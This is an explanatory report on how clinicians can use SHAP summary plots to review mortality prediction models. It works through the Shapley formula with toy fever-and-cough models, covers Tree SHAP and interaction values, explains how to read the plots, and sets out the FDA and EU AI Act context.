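# Using SHAP summary plots for clinical review of mortality models

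## Why clinicians are asked to review mortality models

A mortality model uses data from the medical record to estimate a patient's risk of dying within a stated period, such as the current hospital stay or the next year. Many newer models are too complicated for anyone to read directly, so the researchers who build them often use SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from inputs such as the patient's age, blood pressure and diagnoses. A SHAP summary plot shows these contributions for many patients on one chart. The researchers hope that clinicians who look at the chart will notice when a model depends on something it shouldn't.

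*Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (Karim, Kim and Jeong, 2026) describes a typical mortality model, built from the records of 51,598 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. The model's inputs, called features, were mostly summaries of routine vital signs over the first 24 hours, such as the lowest, highest and last recorded values and the spread. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. About 10% of these patients died in hospital. Because the features summarise a whole day, the model can't produce an estimate until the end of that day, and Karim and colleagues warn against treating it as a prediction made at admission.

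Hospitals use mortality models for different purposes, and the requirements for the estimate vary with the purpose. In triage, staff use the estimate to decide who gets a bed or a senior doctor first. It has to arrive early and put patients in the right order, since a patient wrongly rated low may go without care. Hospitals also use mortality models to prompt conversations about treatment. When a patient's risk over the coming months passes some level, the software suggests that the team ask what treatment the patient would want. This is less urgent, but the number itself matters more because a doctor may repeat it to the family.

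Mortality models are also used to compare hospitals. Analysts add up the estimated risks of a hospital's patients to get an expected number of deaths, then divide the actual number by it, so a hospital with 50 deaths and 40 expected deaths scores 1.25. For this purpose, the features should describe how sick patients were on arrival, not what staff did afterwards. If the model treats a ventilator on day three as a sign of severe illness, a hospital whose poor care put patients on ventilators would get credit for taking harder cases. The same feature might be reasonable in a model that prompts conversations.

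### What the usual scores measure

Researchers mostly judge mortality models on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who die above patients who survive. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC). Among all possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the AUC is the share in which the patient who died had the higher estimated risk, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match actual death rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with an estimated risk of 20% die.

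In a hypothetical group of ten patients, a model gives five a risk of 20%, and one of them dies. It gives the other five a risk of 80%, and four of them die. Calibration is perfect in both groups. To calculate the AUC, each of the 5 patients who died is paired with each of the 5 who survived, which gives 25 pairs. The patient who died had the higher estimate in 16 pairs, the same estimate in 8, and the lower estimate in 1. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80.

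If every estimate is halved, to 10% and 40%, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.80. But the predicted number of deaths falls to 2.5, when 5 occurred. A hospital comparison based on these estimates would make mortality at every hospital look twice as high as it should.

Karim and colleagues' best model, built with the XGBoost software, reached an AUC of 0.803. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival), was 0.080, where lower is better. This is a modest improvement on the 0.093 that would result from giving every patient the average risk of about 10%. If staff acted only on patients with an estimated risk above 50%, the model would pick out 9.1% of those who went on to die. A low figure is expected at that threshold, since few patients in a group with 10% mortality should have a risk above 50%. A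 lower threshold would catch more deaths but cause more false alarms. A hospital can't determine from the AUC or the Brier score whether the threshold it has chosen is safe.

A worse problem, which no choice of threshold will fix, is that the model's estimates depend on how patients were treated. In the ten-patient example, two of the five patients in the low-risk group might have had a dangerous illness and survived because staff sent them straight to intensive care. The 20% estimate would be a fair forecast for such patients under that policy. But if a hospital used the estimate to decide who can do without intensive care, it would take away the treatment that made the estimate accurate. Researchers saw this danger in a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The AUC would still be 0.80 and the calibration would still be perfect, because both describe patients treated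 under the old policy. More testing on the same records won't expose the problem, so someone who knows enough medicine to object has to look at what the model uses.

### Why nobody can just read the model

With older models, looking was easy. A logistic regression adds up one term per feature:

log-odds of death = b₀ + b₁ × age + b₂ × heart rate + …

Log-odds means the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. Each b is a coefficient, a fixed number that a clinician can inspect. If the coefficient for age is 0.04 per year, ten more years add 0.4 to the log-odds, which multiplies any patient's odds of death by about 1.5. A clinician would easily notice a negative coefficient for a dangerous condition.

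Boosted tree models, such as those built with XGBoost, have no such list of coefficients. The software builds a small decision tree (is the lowest blood pressure under 90? if so, is the patient over 70?), then adds more trees, often hundreds, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model adds up their outputs. Age may appear in many trees with different cut-offs, and its effect in each depends on the answers to the questions above it. A neural network has weights that look like coefficients, but they connect the features to intermediate quantities that later layers combine again, so no single weight gives the effect of age.

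SHAP offers a substitute. For each patient, it takes the difference between the model's prediction and its average output over a reference group, and uses a formula from game theory to divide that difference into signed amounts, one per feature. The summary plot has one row per feature, with one dot per patient in each row.

### The argument for review

In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) make a strong case for showing SHAP summary plots to clinicians. They want developers to check that explanations are clinically coherent, compare the leading features with established medical knowledge, and repeat the SHAP calculation over, for example, 1,000 resamples of the data to see whether the feature ranking is stable. In their scheme, a model should fail if its key explanations depend mainly on predictors without a plausible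 mechanism.

For a review of this kind to make patients safer, four things have to be true:

1. The plot shows what the model relies on.
2. Clinicians read the plot correctly.
3. Their endorsement separates safe reliance from unsafe reliance.
4. A bad finding leads to a change in the model or in how the hospital uses it.

The premises describe successive steps, and review fixes a fault only if every step works, so moderately reliable steps aren't enough. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, review would find and fix about 41% of the faults. The rest of the report tests the premises against the evidence.

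Zhang and colleagues' worked example shows why the third premise isn't trivial. In their model of *E. coli* infection (not mortality) in intensive care, SHAP ranked sedative use among the five most influential features. Sedation is something staff do, though it may mark the sickest patients or the ones with the most tubes and catheters. A clinician could defend it as a warning sign and still reject it as a description of the patient's illness, so whether it is "plausible" depends on what the model is for.

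Some researchers would use models that people can read from the start, rather than apply SHAP to complex ones. Zhang and colleagues accept SHAP on a complex model if developers also test its stability and validate it clinically. They also want a readable model as a benchmark when it predicts about as well.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

Researchers who publish a prediction model are expected to follow TRIPOD+AI, a checklist of what such a paper should report. Zhang and colleagues say it covers discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness, among other things. They describe TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI, a companion tool for judging risk of bias, as concerned mainly with complete methods and bias, not with procedures for interpreting a model, and they want their checks to fill that gap. If they are right, a paper can follow the checklist without a clinician having judged any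 of the model's features.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical software that counts as a medical device. The current version of its non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), gives four criteria that software must meet to stay outside that category. The fourth is that the software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient. FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. One of the guidance's examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails partly because the doctor cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". FDA does not name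 SHAP or any other explanation method.

Two of the examples concern mortality, and FDA treats them differently. It doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses patient characteristics and published evidence to estimate 90-day and one-year mortality after a lung transplant, to help with planning and shared decisions. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care remains a device under FDA's oversight. Urgency is a large part of the reason. In FDA's view, a clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion.

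FDA's fourth criterion concerns clinicians' review of individual recommendations at the point of care. A panel's approval of a model before launch, based on a summary plot, would probably not satisfy that criterion by itself.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A mortality model can qualify as high-risk either as a medical device that needs outside assessment or as an emergency triage tool. The European Commission gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it performs no clinical assessment. In *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke notes that a triage tool that is also a medical device would have to meet both sets of rules, though the guidelines it describes were a non-binding draft. A model that analysts use only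 to compare hospitals is probably not high-risk by either route.

For high-risk systems, *Article 13* in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain that output, but only "where applicable". *Article 14* in the same text requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking account of the tools available, and to stay aware of automation bias. A SHAP plot could help a provider meet either duty, but neither article requires one or requires clinicians to approve the features.

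These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, including emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, including medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems. The duties may never take effect in their present form for medical devices. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a Commission proposal to exempt devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later chose to apply particular ones. The European Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device regulations, according to *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación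 de los reglamentos* (2026), from the Spanish outlet Redacción Médica.

### How often clinicians take part

The pressure to show SHAP plots comes mostly from a strong research custom. Mesinovic and Zhu (2026), in *Clinical XAI*, reviewed 97 studies of explainable risk prediction from 2019 to 2024. SHAP applied to ensembles of decision trees was the most popular approach for tabular health records, the kind of data most mortality models use. Only a minority of the papers reported any validation involving clinicians, and the papers were inconsistent about whether the raters agreed with one another. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) had already complained in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, a survey of 89 publications, that the field lacked a common culture of validating explanations clinically.

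Mesinovic and Zhu propose that developers should, at minimum, compare the explanation with existing medical knowledge and have experts review it. A properly done summary-plot review meets only this minimum standard. Beyond it, Mesinovic and Zhu want evidence on whether explanations change the accuracy, speed and confidence of clinicians' decisions, and then on what happens in everyday use.

Reviews that do involve clinicians can be small. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports a pilot study in which ten clinicians each looked at three anonymised cases with several kinds of explanation. They gave SHAP's global plots the highest average rating, 4.5 out of 5, ahead of 4.2 for statements about how a change in the patient would alter the risk. Ratings of how clear and useful clinicians find a plot don't show whether they would spot a bad feature on it. One representative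 comment praised the plot because it "clearly highlights the most important risk drivers". The word "drivers" suggests causes, but Zhang and colleagues caution that SHAP values are not evidence of causes.

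## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP adapts a solution to a problem in game theory. A group of players earn money together and want to divide it fairly, but what each player adds depends on who else is already taking part. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for this in 1953. Several researchers later used the rule to explain predictions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) built on their work and named the method SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

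SHAP treats the features as the players. It divides the difference between one patient's prediction and the baseline, which is the model's average output over the reference group. Each feature's share, positive or negative, is its SHAP value.

### Revealing one feature at a time

The calculation starts with no information about the patient, so the expected output is the baseline. SHAP then adds one feature, such as the patient's age, and the expected output moves up or down. SHAP attributes that change to age. It repeats this for each remaining feature until all of them are known and the expected output equals the model's prediction. The changes therefore add up exactly to the gap between the baseline and the prediction.

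When features are added one at a time, the credit each one gets depends on the order. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a toy model of disease risk, Model A, that has two features, fever and cough. The model outputs 80 if the patient has both symptoms and 0 otherwise. The four combinations are equally common, so the baseline is the average output, (0 + 0 + 0 + 80) / 4 = 20.

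For a patient with both fever and cough, the expected output starts at 20. If fever is revealed first, the expected output rises to 40 because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough, so fever gets +20. Revealing the cough then raises the output to 80, so cough gets +40. In the opposite order, cough gets +20 and fever gets +40. The symptom revealed last gets more credit because it completes the pair. SHAP averages over both orders, which gives each symptom +30. Adding these to the starting value gives 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

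The same steps can also produce negative values. For a patient with a fever but no cough, Model A outputs 0. If fever comes first, fever gets +20 and the lack of a cough gets −40. If cough comes first, the lack of a cough gets −20 and fever gets 0. The averages are +10 for fever and −30 for cough. So a symptom the patient doesn't have can get a contribution of larger magnitude than one the patient does have.

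SHAP values also depend on who is in the reference group. If everyone in it had a cough and half had a fever, Model A's baseline would be 40. For the patient with both symptoms, revealing the cough would change nothing, and fever would get the whole +40. Cough's contribution would drop from 30 to 0, although the model and the patient are the same. Similarly, a team explaining a mortality model will generally get different SHAP values if it uses intensive-care patients as the reference group instead of everyone admitted to the hospital.

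### The formula

With more than two features, the rule is the same: average the change over every possible order. The Shapley formula groups together the orders that give the same change:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i for this patient.
- M is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that are already known when i is revealed, and |S| is how many there are. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
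- v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and v(S ∪ {i}) is the expected output once i is known as well. The second bracket is therefore the change from revealing i.
- The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, there are six orders. Feature i comes first in two of them, so the empty set has a weight of 1/3. Feature i comes last in another two, so the set of both other features also has a weight of 1/3. Each set with one other feature has a weight of 1/6. Grouping the orders by S saves a lot of computation, because ten features have 3,628,800 orders but only 512 different sets can come before any one feature.

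The formula is simple for a logistic regression with independent features. Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. If the coefficient for age is 0.04 per year and the average age is 65, an 80-year-old gets 0.04 × 15 = +0.6 for age. The order in which features are added doesn't affect these values, so SHAP doesn't need to average over different orders.

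### Where older importance measures go wrong

Before SHAP, developers of tree models mostly ranked features with cruder measures. Lundberg and colleagues use a second toy model to show what can go wrong with those measures. Model B differs from Model A only in that a cough adds 10 to the output, with or without a fever. It outputs 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for a cough alone and 0 otherwise, so the baseline is 25.

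For the patient with both symptoms, revealing fever first raises the expected output from 25 to 45, and cough then raises it to 90. In the other order, cough raises it from 25 to 50, and fever then raises it to 90. Averaging over the two orders gives fever 30 (from 20 and 40) and cough 35 (from 45 and 25). Cough should get the larger share, since the only difference from Model A is that cough matters more.

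Three older measures give the opposite ranking. One is gain, which credits each feature with the reduction in prediction error at the splits that use it. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) calculate gain from the mean squared error. Another is split count, the number of times the tree splits on a feature. The third is Ando Saabas's method for explaining a single prediction, which follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its split.

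All three depend on the layout of the tree. Model A's tree splits on fever first and then on cough. Cough is more important in Model B, so that model's tree splits on cough first. The table shows the results.

| Measure | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP value, patient with both symptoms | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Saabas value, same patient | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
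| Average size of SHAP value, all patients | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under the Saabas method, cough's score falls from 40 to 25 when the model starts to use cough more. Its gain and split count fall too, and all three measures rank fever above cough in Model B. A clinician reviewing a mortality model with a gain chart could easily worry about the wrong feature.

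People also seem to find SHAP's division natural, at least in small examples. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed 33 people four simple models of a "sickness score" and asked them to divide the score among fever, cough and headache in three cases for each model. The consensus matched the Shapley-based methods in all twelve cases, while the Saabas method differed in several. But the participants were crowd workers who could see the whole model, so the result is weak evidence about clinicians who look at dozens of features in a model too complex to read.

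### What makes the division unique

The mathematical argument for SHAP rests on three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline plus all of a patient's SHAP values equals the model's output for that patient.
- **Missingness:** a feature gets zero if revealing it never changes the expected output, whichever other features are already known.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that revealing a feature adds at least as much as before at every possible step, that feature's SHAP value can't go down.

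Lundberg and colleagues trained the boosted trees in their mortality model on the original data, leaving in the gaps in the medical record. A tree can split on whether a blood test result is present, so an empty field can get its own SHAP value. SHAP's missingness property does not refer to these gaps.

Revealing cough first adds 20 to the prediction in Model A and 25 in Model B. Revealing it after fever adds 40 in Model A and 45 in Model B. Cough adds more in Model B in both orders, so a consistent method can't give it less credit there than in Model A. The Saabas method is locally accurate but gives cough less credit in Model B.

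Lundberg and Lee state that the Shapley formula is the only way of dividing a prediction into a sum of contributions that has all three properties. They left out a fourth condition, symmetry, which they considered redundant. Symmetry means that two features get equal shares if they change the expected output equally at every step. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on their paper, points out the omission.

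Symmetry is also needed. Suppose a method always reveals fever before cough, whatever the model. The contributions still add up, a useless feature still gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when all its steps grow, so the method has all three properties. But in Model A it gives fever 20 and cough 40, although the two symptoms play identical roles. Symmetry rules this method out, and with symmetry included, the Shapley formula is the only solution. The example also shows that a method that uses a single order can be consistent. The Saabas method is inconsistent because its order changes when the tree changes.

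The uniqueness result also takes v(S), the expected output with some features hidden, as given, but developers have to choose how to calculate it. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two main choices, conditional and interventional expectations, agree only when the features are independent. Vital signs and blood tests rarely are independent, so two teams can both apply the Shapley formula correctly to the same model and patient and get different SHAP values. The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP to gain or split count, but it doesn't single out one correct explanation of a mortality model.

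### Reading contributions in log-odds

Boosted tree models that predict whether a patient will die usually add up their trees' outputs in log-odds, as a logistic regression does with its terms. Their SHAP values are therefore usually in log-odds too. Adding 0.7 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2, but how much the probability changes depends on its starting value.

A contribution of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds of death, but the change in risk depends on the patient's starting risk. At a starting risk of 10%, the odds rise from 0.111 to about 0.224, which is a risk of 18%, or 8 more predicted deaths per 100 patients. At 50%, the odds rise from 1 to about 2, which is a risk of 67%, or 17 more deaths per 100. At 1%, the same contribution adds only about one death per 100.

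A contribution in log-odds has no fixed value in percentage points. If a patient's predicted risk starts at 10% and two features each contribute +0.7, the first raises the risk to 18% and the second raises it to 31%. Whichever feature is added second appears to matter more, even though the two contributions are equal in log-odds.

The baseline can mislead in a similar way. If a reference group has two patients with risks of 1% and 19%, their average risk is 10%, but their average log-odds is about −3.02, which converts back to a risk of only 4.6%. A clinician who is told the baseline is "the average" might reasonably expect it to match the death rate in the reference group, but on the log-odds scale it generally doesn't.

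Some developers convert SHAP values to probabilities to make them easier to read. *Personalized survival probabilities for SARS-CoV-2 positive patients by explainable machine learning* describes a COVID-19 model whose developers calculated SHAP values in log-odds and then scaled them linearly into probabilities. The results are approximate. Lundberg and colleagues point out that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly when the output goes through a non-linear conversion, such as the one from log-odds to probability. To get exact values in probabilities, developers have to repeat the calculation with the probability as the model's output.

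Models that predict how long patients will survive often use another scale, the logarithm of the hazard. The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among people still alive. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of deaths over about 20 years in 14,407 Americans, being a man rather than a woman added about 0.6 to the log-hazard, roughly as much as seven extra years of age. That multiplies the hazard by about 1.8, but it doesn't mean the probability of dying within 20 years is 1.8 times as high. The 2018 paper labels the output of a similar survival model as log-odds, so it helps to check which scale a model uses before interpreting its SHAP values.

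### Calculating SHAP values exactly for trees

The Shapley formula is far too slow to apply directly to most mortality models. The 20-year model has 79 features, which can form 2⁷⁹ different sets, or about 600 billion trillion. A trained model also normally requires an entry for every feature, so to compute v(S), the software needs some way to hide the features that aren't in S.

Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues developed for tree models, deals with both problems. To find v(S), it sends the patient down each tree, following the patient's branch at splits on known features. At a split on a hidden feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training patients who took it. In Model A with only the cough known, the no-fever branch outputs 0 and the fever branch outputs 80. Each branch gets half the weight, so the average is 40, the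 same as before.

If the software did this separately for every set, the number of steps would be proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of end points (leaves) in any tree, and M is the number of features. Tree SHAP instead handles all the sets at once. As it moves down a tree, it tracks what proportion of the sets would reach each branch. It counts sets of different sizes separately because the Shapley formula gives them different weights. It then adds up the results for each tree, since the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

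Tree SHAP reduces the number of steps to about T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree, and D is the largest number of splits between the top of a tree and a leaf. The 20-year model has 6,765 trees, each with a depth of at most 4 and therefore at most 16 leaves. The direct method would take on the order of 6.5 × 10²⁸ steps, compared with about 1.7 million for Tree SHAP. These figures leave out constant factors, which hardly matter when the difference is this large. *GPUTreeShap* describes software that speeds up exact calculation further by running it in parallel on graphics processors.

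### Estimating SHAP values by sampling

Tree SHAP works only for tree-based models. For neural networks and other models, developers usually estimate SHAP values from a sample. One method, Shapley sampling, picks random feature orders and fills in the hidden features with values from randomly chosen training patients. Another, Kernel SHAP, runs the model many times with different sets of features hidden, then fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the regression coefficients equal the SHAP values. They found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer model runs than Shapley sampling for similar accuracy.

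Estimating SHAP values from a random sample of feature orders introduces noise. In Model A, a random order gives fever either 20 or 40, so a single order misses the correct value of 30 by 10. With 100 random orders, the typical error falls to about 1, and halving that error takes 400 orders. In a real model, two features with similar SHAP values might swap places in the ranking if someone reran the calculation.

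Removing most of the noise can take a lot of computation. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg and colleagues (2019) estimated the processor time needed for a kidney disease model with 333 features and 10,745 patient visits. Keeping the typical error to no more than 1% of the tenth-largest feature impact would take 1.8 days. This is a low estimate, because the test used only one reference patient to fill in hidden features.

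Tree SHAP has no sampling noise, so it produces the same SHAP values every time for the same model and settings. But if developers retrain the model on slightly different data, the trees may change, and so may the SHAP values. The repeated resampling that Zhang and colleagues recommend is therefore still useful for tree models, provided developers retrain the model on each resample.

### Interaction values

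A single SHAP value combines what a feature contributes by itself with what it contributes together with other features. SHAP interaction values separate the two. For fever and cough, the interaction is the extra change from knowing both symptoms, beyond the changes from knowing each one separately:

v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither)

For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, the interaction is 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. SHAP splits it equally, so each symptom gets 10 of its 30 points from the interaction and the other 20 from its main effect. In Model B, the interaction is also 20 (90 − 45 − 50 + 25), and fever's main effect is still 20. Only cough's main effect changes, rising from 20 to 25.

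Fever's main effect of 20 in Model A comes from averaging over patients with and without a cough. The term "main effect" can be confusing because it sounds like the effect of fever alone, but a patient with a fever and no cough has an output of 0.

With more than two features, the interaction between each pair is a weighted average over all the sets of other features that might already be known. Tree SHAP can calculate these values exactly, but the computing time is multiplied by the number of features. Sampling takes much longer, and Lundberg estimated that it would need 3.3 years of processor time for the kidney disease model.

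Developers can also look for interactions by comparing ordinary SHAP values between groups of patients. In *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies*, Yan, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) did this with a model of falls in 245,614 older patients and flagged 221 possible interactions. Adding these to a conventional survival model raised its C-index, a measure of ranking similar to the AUC, from 0.805 to 0.811, so the interactions contributed a little information about risk.

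Interactions can matter more for individual patients. In the 20-year mortality model, the SHAP value for a systolic blood pressure of 180 ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 on the log-hazard scale across patients. Lundberg and colleagues used interaction values to trace most of this spread to age. The model added more risk for high blood pressure in younger people than in older ones. A clinician who saw only the SHAP value for one patient's blood pressure could not tell how much of it depended on the patient's age.

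## How to read a summary plot

One patient's SHAP values are a short list of numbers. A summary plot combines the lists of many patients on one chart. Building a small plot by hand makes large ones easier to read.

### Building a plot from five patients

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from age, blood potassium and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The model starts at −5.05 on the log-odds scale and adds three terms:

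- 0.04 for each year of age
- 1.25 if lactate is 4 mmol/L or higher
- 0.5 if potassium is below 3.5 or above 5.0 mmol/L

The plot shows five invented patients, who are also the reference group. The model's terms don't affect one another, so a feature's SHAP value is the patient's term minus the average term, as in a logistic regression. An 85-year-old, 20 years above the average age, gets +0.80 for age. Only one of the five has high lactate, so the average lactate term is 1.25 / 5 = 0.25. That patient's lactate value is 1.25 − 0.25 = +1.00, and the other four get −0.25 each.

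| Patient | Age | SHAP value | Lactate | SHAP value | Potassium | SHAP value | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | −0.80 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 4.2 | −0.20 | 4% |
| B | 55 | −0.40 | 6.0 | +1.00 | 4.0 | −0.20 | 17% |
| C | 65 | 0.00 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 6.1 | +0.30 | 12% |
| D | 75 | +0.40 | 1.2 | −0.25 | 4.4 | −0.20 | 11% |
| E | 85 | +0.80 | 2.0 | −0.25 | 2.9 | +0.30 | 24% |

The horizontal axis shows the SHAP value, with a vertical line at zero. The five dots in the age row are evenly spaced from −0.80 to +0.80. In the lactate row, four dots have a SHAP value of −0.25 and one is far to the right. The software stacks dots that would overlap, so the four form a small column. The thickness of a row shows only how many patients have similar SHAP values.

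The software then colours each dot by the patient's value for that feature, usually from blue for low to red for high. Each row has its own colour scale. The age row runs from blue on the left to red on the right, and the lone lactate dot at +1.00 is red. In the potassium row, the two dots on the right represent the patient with the lowest potassium (blue) and the patient with the highest (red), while the normal values are on the left.

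The software orders the rows by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring sign. Age comes first with 0.48, then lactate with 0.40 and potassium with 0.24. According to the *beeswarm plot* page of SHAP's documentation, this order favours features with broad average effects over those with rare, large ones. Developers can instead sort by the largest single SHAP value, which would put lactate first.

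The default order can place a rare but dangerous condition far down the plot. If a condition adds 2 to the predicted log-odds of death for the 1% of patients who have it, its SHAP value is +1.98 for each of them and −0.02 for everyone else. Its mean absolute SHAP value is then about 0.04, a twelfth of the figure for age, even though the condition multiplies the predicted odds of death by more than seven.

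### Reading the NHANES I plot

Lundberg and colleagues introduced the summary plot in 2018 with a model of deaths over about 20 years. They trained the model on 14 features from 9,932 people in NHANES I, an American health survey from the early 1970s. The larger 20-year model in the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues uses data from the same survey, including 4,785 deaths.

Age is in the top row, and its dots spread widely, changing smoothly from blue to red as the predicted risk rises. This is expected in a survey of adults of many ages, since a person's age at the start strongly predicts whether they will be alive 20 years later. Because all the rows share one horizontal axis, the wide spread for age leaves the dots for weaker features crowded around zero. A reviewer may need a second plot without age to see the colours of those dots clearly.

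Sex is the next most important feature in SHAP's *NHANES I Survival Model*, a worked example in the software's documentation. Its row has two clusters, one per sex, and the colours depend on how the developers coded the feature. Here women are coded 1 and men 0, so the red dots are women and the blue dots, on the higher-risk side, are men. A reader who assumed the opposite would think the model predicted higher risk for women. SHAP's *Scatter Density vs. Violin Plot* leaves the coding of a sex row unclear: "here blue will mean male (or female?)". Developers can avoid the problem by naming the feature "female" instead of "sex".

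Many of the medical measurements have a long tail to the right and hardly any to the left. In the 2018 plot, systolic blood pressure makes a large difference only for the minority of people with high readings. The invented lactate row has the same shape. Most people's results are normal, so the baseline already reflects a nearly normal result. A normal reading therefore lowers the prediction only slightly, but a very abnormal one can raise it a lot.

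The horizontal scale is the log-hazard, because the NHANES I model is a Cox model, a common type of survival model. SHAP's documentation still calls the scale log-odds, as the 2018 paper did. The two scales differ little when deaths are rare, but about a third of the people in the 2019 data died. For someone with a one-in-three risk, doubling the odds raises the risk to 50%. Doubling the hazard throughout the period cuts the chance of survival from 2/3 to (2/3)² = 4/9, so the risk rises to 56%. Developers can avoid the confusion by using SHAP to explain the probability of death by a fixed time. CRAN's *08. Interpreting the Black Box with SHAP & survex*, a guide to survival software for R, uses 100 months.

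### Four questions for each row

A reviewer can work down the plot and ask the same four questions of every row.

1. Is the feature one you would expect? In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer's Disease Using Interpretable Regression*, palliative care, acute respiratory failure and do-not-resuscitate orders all raised the predicted risk. A clinician would expect patients with any of these to die more often. But two of the three record decisions about care, so the reviewer still has to consider whether they suit the model's purpose. It's also worth listing the features you expect before seeing the plot, because a missing row is much harder to notice than a strange one.

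2. Which colour is on which side? If red is on the right, high values raise the prediction. For oxygen saturation, a clinician would expect blue on the right, since low oxygen is dangerous. The side shows how the feature moved the prediction, not what would happen if staff changed its value.

3. Does the pattern run in one direction? A row that goes steadily from blue to red is easy to describe. If both colours appear on the same side, either the effect is U-shaped or it depends on other features. A yes/no feature can't have a U-shaped effect, so mixed colours there point to interactions, or to noise if the developers estimated the SHAP values by sampling. Several diagnoses and administrative features in the Alzheimer's model had scattered patterns of this kind.

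4. Who is in the tail? Someone has to open the records of the patients whose dots lie far from the rest. They may be the sickest patients in the hospital, or a clerk may have typed a potassium of 4.1 as 41. A tail might also consist entirely of patients from one ward. The dots look the same in each case.

These questions are most useful when clinicians can ask the people who built the model. *Supporting long-term condition management* describes sessions in which a clinical team and data scientists discussed SHAP plots of a 12-month mortality model. The group judged the model biologically plausible and saw no obvious biases. The published plot uses generalised names for its 20 features, some distinguished only by a number, so an outside reader can't check that judgement row by row.

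### Turning to a dependence plot

The potassium row in the five-patient plot is easy to interpret because it has few dots. With thousands of patients, the blue and red dots on the right would overlap, and a reader might conclude that potassium has no clear effect. A dependence plot separates the same dots by putting the measured value on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value on the vertical axis. For the invented patients, the contributions would be high at both ends of the potassium range and low in the middle.

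*Interpretable machine learning prediction of all-cause mortality* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used such plots with later NHANES surveys, covering 47,261 people and 151 features. Uric acid had a U-shaped relationship with predicted death within five years. Other curves had thresholds. Predicted risk rose with urinary albumin but levelled off above 250 μg/mL. It also rose as blood albumin fell below 43 g/L, and then rose sharply at around 35 g/L. A clinician can compare numbers like these with the ranges used in practice, but can't read them from the colours of a summary plot.

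The curves can also change with the prediction period. In the one-year model of Qiu and colleagues, high potassium carried more risk than low potassium, but in the five-year model low potassium was at least as risky. The sodium curve changed more, with low sodium reducing the predicted risk in the one-year model and raising it in the five-year model. Clinicians usually regard low sodium as a bad sign, so the one-year curve is worth questioning. Reviewers need to know the prediction period before they decide that a curve looks wrong.

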